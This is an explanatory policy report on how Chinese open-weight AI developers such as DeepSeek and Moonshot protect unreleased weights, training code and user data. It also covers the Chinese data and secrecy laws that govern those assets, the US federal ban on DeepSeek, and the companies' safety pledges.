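# Information security at DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight AI developers

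## What a developer that publishes weights still keeps private

The developer of an open-weight AI model posts its trained weights online for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs private, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish many of theirs. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model*, wrote that the Chinese firms do this to compete with richer American rivals, because free models win users quickly and the Chinese firms have smaller budgets and limited access to the best chips.

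An open-weight developer publishes only its finished weights, on a date it chooses. Until then, the weights are as secret as those of any closed model. Most of what went into making them stays secret even after release. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that the developer still keeps its training data, the programs that prepare the data and the code that runs the training private. It also holds passwords and customers' conversations, which it never meant to publish.

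### The companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 model. It grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund also started by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang himself held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before its first outside funding round in June 2026, according to unnamed people quoted in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, though press accounts often call High-Flyer the parent company. A state-backed AI fund is the only outside investor from that round with voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

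DeepSeek's largest current model is V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight), according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches New AI Model as Funding Rumors Spread* (2026). In October 2026 the company updated its smaller, cheaper line with V4.1-Flash-1017, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. The largest are Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which both have more than two trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk. Alibaba is less open with some models than with others. Heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) that this was a business decision, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

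Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. When Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, they compared it with one of these models, GLM-5.2.

Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

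### From training run to download

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a convenient model to follow, because Moonshot dated and described several steps on its way to the public.

To build such a model, engineers collect text, code and images, discard what they do not want and convert the rest into a form the training code can read. The training run then adjusts the weights in small steps. At intervals the code saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that the whole run is not lost if it crashes and researchers can compare the model at different stages of training. By the end, the developer has a set of checkpoints and notes on which experiments worked and which failed.

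Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning K3 trained further. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software grades the attempts, and the training code shifts the weights towards whatever earned good grades. Moonshot had released K3's weights on 27 July 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), so anyone could download the starting point during the last three months of this work. Moonshot kept private the systems it used to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro: a framework for reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas, sealed-off environments in which the model could run programs, a scheduler for the model's attempts, and a platform for checking that the tasks were sound.

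Moonshot also had more than one version of its model, and it removed cyber-related data from the training material for the one it meant to publish. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that version scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without having that data removed scored 90.5%. If Moonshot kept the stronger version, its weights are a private asset with no release date.

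On 23 October Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to customers through its apps and its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried it that day and noted that the weights were not yet open, so customers could use the model but not download it. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that the weights went up on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 4 November, twelve days later. For K3 the gap was eleven days, counting from the announcement on 16 July in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. DeepSeek has sometimes left no gap. In December 2025 it launched V3.2 and linked to the weights in the same announcement (DeepSeek, 2025), so those weights were private only before the launch.

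A developer that hosts its model also has user records to keep private, and these can be large. *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026), a profile of Moonshot and DeepSeek, reports that DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek's software for building AI agents, had 1.54 million daily users, according to the company's own count of 4 November.

Publication itself can be fairly generous. With K3's weights Moonshot released a technical report, some of the low-level code that makes the model run fast, a communication library and tools for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). It held back the complete training data and parts of the training process, as Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* noted. For an open-weight developer in general, the position after release looks like this:

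| Asset | What it includes | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The finished model | Public |
| Checkpoints and other versions | Copies saved during training; variants the developer chose not to release | Usually private |
| Training code | Software for training, grading and scheduling | Mostly private, though developers release selected parts |
| Data pipeline | The training data and the programs that filter and prepare it | Private |
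| Research notes | Results, failed experiments, plans for the next model | Private, apart from what the technical report covers |
| Credentials | Passwords, access keys, certificates | Private |
| User records | Conversations, uploaded files, account details | Private |

### Who might want the private part, and how they could get it

A rival company can already download the published weights, but it doesn't have the training code or a list of failed experiments, which would save it months of trial and error. A foreign intelligence service might care more about user records, or about learning what the next model can do before its own government has to deal with it. Criminals can sell personal data, extort the company that lost it, or use a stolen key to run computing jobs on someone else's account. Staff who leave for a competitor take their knowledge of the developer's methods with them,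 even if they take no files.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar range of attackers, from amateur hackers to states, but for closed models, which it calls more attractive targets because they are on average more capable. That reason for considering Chinese developers less attractive targets has weakened. Willison reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still private on the day he wrote, 55 points on its general index, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A single composite score proves little about any one skill, but it suggests that Moonshot's private weights were worth stealing.

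The simplest way in is through an exposed server, which anyone on the internet can access without a password. In January 2025, outside researchers found a DeepSeek database exposed this way. Stolen credentials work nearly as well and are harder to notice because the intruder looks like an employee. Actual employees may already have permission to copy the files.

Working with partners increases the number of people who could access a developer's private weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, developers tend to train on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, but serving a model to customers spreads its weights over rented chips and shared data centres. Chinese developers may lack that control even during training. Graylin and colleagues found that China's most advanced training still relies largely on foreign chips in the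 class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which the companies reach through offshore partners. Checkpoints from those runs would then pass through machines owned by others and subject to another country's law.

This matters for the last route, legal compulsion. A government can order a developer, or the owner of the data centre it rents, to hand over files, and the public may never hear of it.

The assets also differ in how easily they can be stolen or leaked. K3's weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to an estimate in Digital Trends. Copying them over a one-gigabit connection would take about three hours at full speed, long enough for a monitoring system to detect the transfer. An access key is a line of text, and someone can pass on an idea for a better training method in conversation. A developer might therefore guard its weights well and still lose the information it would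 keep private after publishing them.

It is hard to judge from the public record how often any of this happens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no known case of a confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights from any company as of December 2025. But an insider's secret copying or a secret court order would leave no public record, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence of good security.

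### Why theft before release matters

The most obvious benefit of stealing weights before their release is time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. A company about to publish its weights would lose much less. Someone who copied Moonshot's finished K3.1 Pro on the day the API opened would have been twelve days ahead of the public. Stealing an earlier checkpoint would have given a longer lead, but probably only weeks or a few months, because Moonshot had announced K3 only 99 days before K3.1 Pro. Even a lead that short matters when developers release models so often. DeepSeek alone listed four model releases between 13 August and 17 October 2026.

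A thief may also learn training methods that the developer did not plan to disclose. The final weights show how a model is built but give only hints of how it was trained. A series of checkpoints, together with the training code, would show much more, such as when engineers changed the data and what happened next. Moonshot chose what to include in K3's technical report, but a thief could learn what it left out. Those methods would remain useful for building the next model even after the stolen model's weights had been released.

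I think the most serious leak would be one that left the developer unable to withhold a model, but that claim needs a concrete example to support it.

Moonshot's own policy gives it a reason to protect unreleased weights. When it introduced K3.1 Pro, the company said it aims not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, The Indian Express reported. It can keep to that policy only while it controls the files. Moonshot can cut off a user or repair a safeguard on a model it hosts, but it can do little of either once copies spread. The gap between its two versions of K3.1 Pro gives a rough idea of the stakes. The unfiltered version failed 9.5% of problems, against 19% for the other. Moonshot ran that test itself, and no outsider had verified the result when it announced the model.

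The argument is weaker for the older K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American institutes found K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits. An attacker therefore gained about as much from the public download as from a theft. The case for secrecy before release becomes stronger as developers start to hold capabilities back. It would be stronger still if the state took part in the decision, as it would under the export licences for certain weights that Chinese ministries proposed in October 2026.

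### How good the evidence is

Technical findings by outsiders are the best evidence on these companies' security. A researcher who reaches a database without a password can record its address, the date and the contents, and the company or other researchers can check the account. But such work covers only systems that face the internet, and finding those secure doesn't show how the company runs the training cluster behind them.

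Legal texts rank next. They specify what a company must do and which officials can demand its data, but they are poor evidence of how its engineers usually work.

Company statements rank lower as evidence because a company knows its own systems best but has an incentive to describe them favorably. Some claims are easy to check. Moonshot, for example, promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November and did so that day. Outsiders can't check claims about internal access controls in the same way.

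Press reports from unnamed sources rank last because readers cannot judge what the source knew or wanted. But they are often the only evidence of what happens inside a company, and applying the ranking mechanically can mislead. In July 2026, laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. The ministries published their draft in October. The press reports were a better guide to what was coming than the laboratory leaders, who may have known nothing of the plan.

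## Chinese data-security and secrecy law

China's Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, covers almost everything an AI developer keeps on a computer. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, according to *Translation* (2021) from Stanford University's DigiChina project. Model weights, checkpoints, training sets, source code and chat logs all fit that definition. The law requires developers to protect this data from outsiders and to cooperate when China's police or security services want it.

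The Cybersecurity Law regulates the networks on which data sits. Its first amendment since 2017, which has 14 articles, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Regulation on Network Data Security Management, which took effect in January 2025 and sets out detailed rules under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. The regulation applies to all electronic data that networks process or generate, according to Cooley's *China Issues Network Data Security Management Regulations* (2024). It therefore covers a model checkpoint stored on a company server. The State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, governs information that officials have classified.

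### Ordinary, important and core data

Article 21 of the Data Security Law grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would result if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or stole it. Core data, the highest grade, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important parts of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is the next grade, and lawyers usually call the rest ordinary or general data.

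The Data Security Law does not define "important data" and leaves ministries and regional governments to write catalogues of it. Article 62 of the 2025 regulation defines it as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or data of a certain precision and scale, whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety.

The test for important data is vague, so the procedure matters more than the wording. Under Article 29 of the *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (translated by Sabio, 2024), a company identifies data it thinks may be important and declares it to the authorities. If the responsible department agrees, it notifies the company or publishes its decision. Under Article 37, a company that has followed the rules on identifying and declaring data need not apply for an export assessment of important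 data unless a department has notified it, or announced publicly, that the data is important.

### What the developer must do to guard its data

Article 27 of the Data Security Law requires every company that handles data to have a management system for the whole life of the data, train staff in security and protect the data by technical means. Article 29 requires the company to watch for risks, fix flaws at once, and tell users and regulators about a breach. The 2025 regulation is a little more specific. Article 9 lists encryption, backups, access control and authentication, and Article 19 requires providers of generative AI to strengthen the security of their training data.

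The Cybersecurity Law ties the protection of a system to the damage a successful attack would do, using five ranks. A note in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, explains the ranks. An attack on a rank 1 system would harm only the interests of particular people and organisations, while an attack on a rank 5 system would pose an exceptionally severe threat to national security. Article 23 requires network operators to put someone in charge of security, defend against intrusions, use measures such as encryption, and keep network logs for at least six months. The logs could help investigators after a theft of model weights.

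None of these articles specifies how engineers should protect a model. Article 20 of the amended law, which covers AI, commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening its supervision of AI risks, but gives developers no specific security duty. A company could probably comply with most of these articles and still let too many employees copy its checkpoints.

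A company that handles important data must also name a person and a department responsible for data security and send regulators a risk assessment, which Article 33 of the 2025 regulation makes annual. Under Article 30, the person responsible must belong to the company's management team and may report directly to the regulator. For some types and amounts of important data, the company must check the backgrounds of that person and staff in key posts, and it can ask the police or state security for help with these checks.

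Some of these duties may apply to AI companies because of how many users they have. Article 28 extends Article 30, and the rules on mergers and bankruptcies in Article 32, to any company that handles the personal information of more than ten million people. A popular chatbot easily passes that number, so its operator needs a qualified security chief even if officials have never classed the model's weights as important data.

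The fines are modest for companies of this size. Article 45 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, official English text) sets fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for neglecting the basic duties, and 500,000 to 2 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or causes serious consequences such as a massive breach. At the exchange rate CSET gives, 2 million yuan is about $294,000, which is trivial compared with DeepSeek's June funding round. In serious cases, the same article also lets regulators suspend the business or revoke its licence, which is a much better reason to comply. The maximum fine under the amended Cybersecurity Law is higher, at 10 million yuan, according to Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed* (2025).

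### Is a checkpoint important data, a state secret or a trade secret?

For weights to count as important data, a leak would have to directly endanger national security, the economy or the public. That is hard to argue for a model the company plans to post online two weeks later, but easier for one it has decided to withhold. An official could reasonably conclude that the theft of Moonshot's unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro would threaten public safety. But until a department listed such weights or notified Moonshot, the extra duties for important data would not clearly apply.

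Training sets are more likely to contain important data than weights are. Text from public websites is unlikely to qualify, but a developer may also have bought maps, medical records or industrial measurements that a ministry's catalogue lists as important data. The Data Security Law has no rule for training a model on such data, so it doesn't settle whether the weights take on the data's grade.

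Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a state secret must have a vital bearing on national security and interests, officials must have identified it through legal procedures, and only a limited group may know it for a set time. Article 13 lists science and technology among the possible subjects. Article 14 sets three levels of secrecy, from confidential to top secret, according to the harm a leak would cause. Under Article 15, the national secrecy administration decides the scope of state secrets, alone or with other central bodies.

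A model checkpoint becomes a state secret only if someone with the authority to classify it does so, however valuable or dangerous it is. Implementing rules from 2024 require bodies with that authority to keep lists of their state secrets, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). A private company training a general chatbot would normally be outside this system, but if it had a contract with the military or a state laboratory, the customer might classify the data, the resulting model or both. Staff who handle classified material need permission to travel abroad.

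Lawyers describe the extent of the 2024 revision differently, but their accounts are compatible. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) stresses that the law kept its broad definition of a state secret. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* (2024) compared the text with the 2010 version and found mostly technical updates. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* adds that the changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. The law therefore affects most AI developers only marginally.

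Trade-secret law fits an unreleased checkpoint best. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects commercial information that is not publicly known, has commercial value, and is kept confidential through measures taken by its owner. This protection does not require official approval. A developer loses it for the final weights when it publishes them, but keeps it for the training code and unreleased checkpoints.

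Regulators can fine anyone who takes or misuses a trade secret up to 5 million yuan, and the owner can sue them for damages. Article 219 of the Criminal Law also allows up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to ten years in especially serious ones. Under Article 219-1, people who steal or supply trade secrets for foreign organisations face up to five years in prison, or at least five years if the circumstances are serious. This is a strong deterrent against an employee selling a checkpoint abroad, but the checkpoint might not qualify as a trade secret if the developer took no steps to keep it confidential.

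| Status | How a checkpoint would get it | What it requires of the developer | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Automatically, as an electronic record | Basic security and breach reporting | Up to 500,000 yuan; up to 2 million after a massive breach |
| Important data | A department lists it or notifies the developer | A security chief, yearly risk reports and an assessment before export | Up to 10 million yuan for serious illegal export |
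| Core data | Officials tie it to national security or the lifelines of the economy | Stricter controls than for important data | 2 to 10 million yuan for violations that endanger the state's interests; possible prosecution |
| State secret | An authorised body classifies it | Secrecy controls and restricted access | Normally five to ten years in prison for supplying it abroad, and up to life in especially serious cases, under Article 111 of the Criminal Law |
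| Trade secret | It has value, the public doesn't know it and the developer guards it | Reasonable confidentiality measures | Up to ten years in prison for taking it; longer terms are possible if it goes abroad |

The table's categories overlap. For example, a checkpoint could be both important data and a trade secret, and the developer would then have duties to the state and rights against anyone who stole it.

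### Three requests for one checkpoint

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou stores on its own servers a checkpoint from a model it plans to release in two months. No department has designated the checkpoint as important data, and nobody has classified it.

If a partner in Singapore that rents out advanced chips asks a Chinese developer for a copy of its model weights to continue training there, China's data laws allow the transfer fairly easily. The developer has to secure the transfer and would want a confidentiality clause in the contract to preserve its trade secret, but it does not need an export assessment for important data. The export licences that Chinese ministries proposed for some weights in October 2026 would be a separate requirement.

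If a department had declared the checkpoint important data, the transfer would take much longer. Under Article 31 of the 2025 regulation, the developer would first have to assess whether the partner was trustworthy, needed the file and had adequate defences. Article 12 would require the developer to sign a contract on how the partner could use the checkpoint, supervise the partner, and keep records for at least three years. The developer would also have to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If it sent the file without passing, it could be fined between 100,000 and 1 million yuan under Article 46 of the Data Security Law, or up to 10 million in serious cases.

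Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies any data stored in the country, whatever its security grade, without approval from the Chinese authorities. If an American court hearing a copyright lawsuit ordered a developer to produce a model checkpoint stored in China, the developer would need that approval first. If it complied without approval, regulators could fine it up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if serious consequences followed.

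A US court might still order the developer to disclose the data. The US Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case about French aircraft makers, that a foreign law against disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order it. The developer would then have to break one country's rules or persuade officials in both to agree. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law covers only data stored in China, so it would not protect the copy in Singapore. A court order served on the Singapore partner would raise questions under Singapore's law.

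Article 35 of China's Data Security Law allows the police and state security to obtain a company's data when they need it to safeguard national security or investigate a crime. They must complete what the official translation calls "strict approval formalities", and the company must cooperate. The article does not mention a judge or provide a procedure for contesting the request. If the company refuses, Article 48 allows regulators to fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and the managers responsible up to 100,000 yuan each.

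The developer has some legal protection after it hands over the file. Article 38 of the Data Security Law requires state bodies to keep trade secrets confidential when they collect data for their official duties, and Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law lets regulators use information they obtain through cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity purposes. But the agency now has a copy on its own systems, and the developer can't check how secure those systems are.

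Chinese law protects a checkpoint better from foreigners than from the Chinese state. The bar on giving data to foreign courts covers every grade of data, while a Chinese agency needs only a lawful purpose and approval from within the state to obtain it. The maximum fine for helping a foreign court is also ten times the maximum for refusing a Chinese agency.

Ordinary compliance also gives the state information about how the assets are protected. The yearly report on important data must describe the company's encryption and access controls, how well they work, the risks it has found and the incidents it has had. Article 33 of the regulation excludes the contents of the data from the report. A spy who obtained a collection of these reports could still learn which companies were easiest to break into.

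### Intelligence work and software flaws

When foreign governments warn about Chinese companies, they most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for the necessary help. Unlike Article 35 of the Data Security Law, neither article is specific to data, so the help might include an introduction, the use of a room or an engineer's time.

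Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law is narrower, requiring network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crime. For an AI developer, that could plausibly include retrieving a user's conversations or explaining how to run an unreleased model. An agency that obtained a checkpoint might struggle to use it without such help, since the weights of a new design are of limited value without matching software.

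China also collects information about software flaws before most people know about them. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued a rule that took effect on the same day as the Data Security Law. It requires makers of network hardware or software to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rule also calls on the ministries to share this information with one another in real time. People who find a flaw may not pass unpublished details to anyone overseas except the product's maker.

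If DeepSeek learned of a flaw in its agent software, Harness, that let an outsider run commands on a user's machine, it would have to start fixing the flaw immediately and report it within two days. If the flaw threatened national security or the public interest, Article 10 of the 2025 regulation would shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours. Because a repair could take longer than either deadline, officials could know of a working way into users' computers while those users were still exposed.

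The reporting duty has an ordinary defensive purpose. A ministry that learns of a flaw early can warn hospitals and power companies and press a slow vendor to fix it. But state security agencies could use the same report for an attack, and the rule's provision for sharing makes that easier. The Cybersecurity Law limits how regulators may use information, but outsiders have little means of checking whether officials comply.

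It is less clear how the rule applies to flaws in a model itself. A bug in the program that serves the model to customers is plainly a software flaw, but a prompt that makes the model ignore its safety training is harder to classify, because the fault is in learned behaviour and a patch may not exist.

### Broad and narrow readings

Read broadly, these provisions make anything a Chinese developer holds available to the state. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework* (2024) describes the 2025 regulation as part of a system for broad supervision at home and abroad, with national and local bodies overseeing how companies protect data. Article 24 of the Data Security Law lends some support to this reading. It lets the state review any data handling that may affect national security, and the decision is final. National security is a flexible concept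 in Chinese law, and a leading AI model could easily fall under it.

The narrow reading rests on the conditions attached to each power. Article 35 applies only to national security and criminal investigations, and it requires prior approval. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires help only in accordance with the law, and the same statute forbids intelligence officers to leak trade secrets. On this reading, an official would have no right to obtain a checkpoint for a favoured competitor, and a company could lawfully refuse.

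The narrow reading fits the text better, but it protects a developer only if somebody enforces the conditions. The approval comes from within the state, the agency may forbid the company to discuss the request, and Article 35 provides no independent check. A Chinese company also depends on the government for licences, contracts and sometimes, as at DeepSeek, capital. A manager with a good legal argument against a request would therefore have strong reasons not to use it.

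For anyone deciding whether to trust a Chinese developer with secrets, the broad reading is therefore the safer assumption about what the state could obtain. The statutes don't show how often the state requests information.

### The US ban and Beijing's reply

The American government adopted the broad reading in an order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed it on 24 July 2026, and his department made it public on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but most other reports give July.

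The order uses a 2018 law on security risks in the government's supply chain. Unless they obtain an exception, civilian agencies must stop buying and remove DeepSeek products and other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order excludes national security systems, which come under the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Several bodies had acted earlier. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025.

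The department's main legal argument is that China's government can compel access to DeepSeek's servers, which are in China. The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies* quotes the department as saying that the law there gives the government "extensive authority" over private companies' infrastructure. Federal workers who type sensitive material into DeepSeek's app could therefore be sending it to Beijing. The department also objected that DeepSeek collects personal details and can track users' devices, and it cited outside research that found serious flaws in the company's iPhone app. CyberScoop observed that some of these privacy concerns could also apply to American AI services.

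The argument from Chinese law works for DeepSeek's own app but is weaker for a tool that an American company builds on the published weights and runs on American servers. Prompts sent to that tool need not reach Hangzhou, so a Chinese agency would have none to collect there under Article 35. For such tools, the department has to rely on its other claim, that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

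China's government responded the day after publication. Chan's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and politicising technology and trade. The Commerce Ministry went further and demanded that the United States revoke the restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The ministry said the order ignored an understanding between the two presidents, and it promised "all necessary measures" in response.

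Article 26 of the Data Security Law lets China retaliate against countries that impose discriminatory restrictions on trade or investment in data and data technology. The Commerce Ministry called the American order discriminatory, but neither The Korea Times nor *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, says the ministry invoked that article.

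In the reported statements, the ministries said that the ban was unfair to Chinese companies. They did not explain when state security may demand a company's files, or say whether it had ever demanded DeepSeek's.

China's published statutes give the state the legal power to demand data from DeepSeek. But reports on the US order banning DeepSeek from government agencies describe no occasion when a Chinese agency used that power on the company, whether for user records or for unreleased weights. MeriTalk reports that the order cites forensic analyses and the transmission of prompts and answers to servers in China, a technical claim that outsiders can test. *China critica la prohibición estadounidense de la IA DeepSeek en sus agencias* (2026), an AFP report published by Teleamazonas, says that no security incident caused by Chinese models was on record at the time of the ban.

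The nearest official allegation dates from September 2026, when three American agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two other Chinese companies had copied the abilities of American models by collecting their answers on a large scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If that is right, Chinese officials knew what the companies were taking from abroad, but it would not follow that they had access to the companies' own checkpoints.

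## What Chinese developers have promised and disclosed about security

In May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory. Each organisation agreed to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". An insider threat is the risk that employees or contractors misuse their legitimate access.

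This promise suits open-weight developers because it covers weights before release and checkpoints they never publish. But it leaves out training code, training data and access keys, and the word "invest" sets no minimum. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company behind the leaders could argue that they don't apply to it yet.

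The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would explain, among other things, the signatory's security controls for unreleased weights. A signatory could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but would still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government, which for Zhipu is the Chinese government.

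*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. Two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed just before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to a 7 February 2025 report by the regulatory news service MLex (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not signed by then.

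By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American group that tests AI models. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so, and neither had some others, including France's Mistral. Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, finished collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Outsiders therefore have Z.ai's promise, but not the description of its controls on unreleased weights that the framework was due to contain.

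### The Chinese industry pledge

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Huawei and Tencent. Singer confirms that DeepSeek also signed, though the English list of signatories seems to name it as "Beijing DeepQuest AI". Moonshot was not in this first group.

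China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and a think tank under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), published the pledge. Singer argues that this backing gives the pledge particular weight, because an earlier pledge from the alliance led to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 therefore had reason to expect that some of its promises would become law.

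Two of the six commitments deal with information security. In the third, companies promise to protect training data and watch for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading material in the training set. They also promise to encrypt operational data and restrict access to it in order to protect business secrets, user privacy and the databases that users upload. In the fourth, they promise to monitor the hardware and software on which they deploy AI, prepare for security incidents, and run regular penetration tests, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points.

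Neither commitment mentions model weights. The third covers business secrets, which could include weights, but it seems to be about customers' data, because it groups business secrets with users' files and bars models from revealing such material in their answers. The fourth covers deployment, so read literally it leaves out the cluster where a developer trains its models and saves its checkpoints.

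| Subject | Seoul commitments | Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Cybersecurity safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Insiders | Safeguards against insider threats | Not mentioned, though companies restrict access to operational data |
| Training data | Not mentioned | Protection policies and checks for poisoning |
| User records | Not mentioned | Encryption and access controls |
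| Servers | Covered only as part of protecting weights | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident response |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Companies encourage people to find and report them | Not mentioned |
| Public account | A safety framework | Disclosure of security measures |

Singer considers the Chinese text more comprehensive on data and infrastructure security, and the table supports him. But the Seoul text is stronger on preventing the theft of unreleased models. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both, so they have promised to protect their weights as well as their users' records. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese one, which doesn't specifically commit them to guard unreleased weights or defend against insiders.

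The pledge had little visible effect at first. Weeks after DeepSeek signed it, outside researchers found one of the company's databases open to the internet, a fault that a routine penetration test should catch.

In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, released an expanded version of the commitments at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* ("China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework", 2025) adds promises on international cooperation and on the misuse of advanced AI. It leaves the clauses on data and infrastructure almost unchanged, so it still doesn't mention model weights.

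It is disputed whether DeepSeek declined to sign this version. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, wrote that the company was conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments. A reader commented on the article that there had been no second round to sign, only a plan for future work. CnAISDA's announcement fits the reader's account better, since it names the research institutions that released the framework and lists no company signatures. DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that it had backed away from its earlier promises.

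### What the companies have disclosed since

By January 2026 the number of signatories to the Chinese pledge had risen to 22, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance. In July 2025, 18 companies had published accounts of what they had done to keep their promises. CAICT counted 43 practices in these accounts, a little over two per company, covering subjects such as security teams, risk limits, test attacks on models, and emergency response. The report doesn't name the companies, but the reader who challenged Elmgren and colleagues said that DeepSeek was one of the 18.

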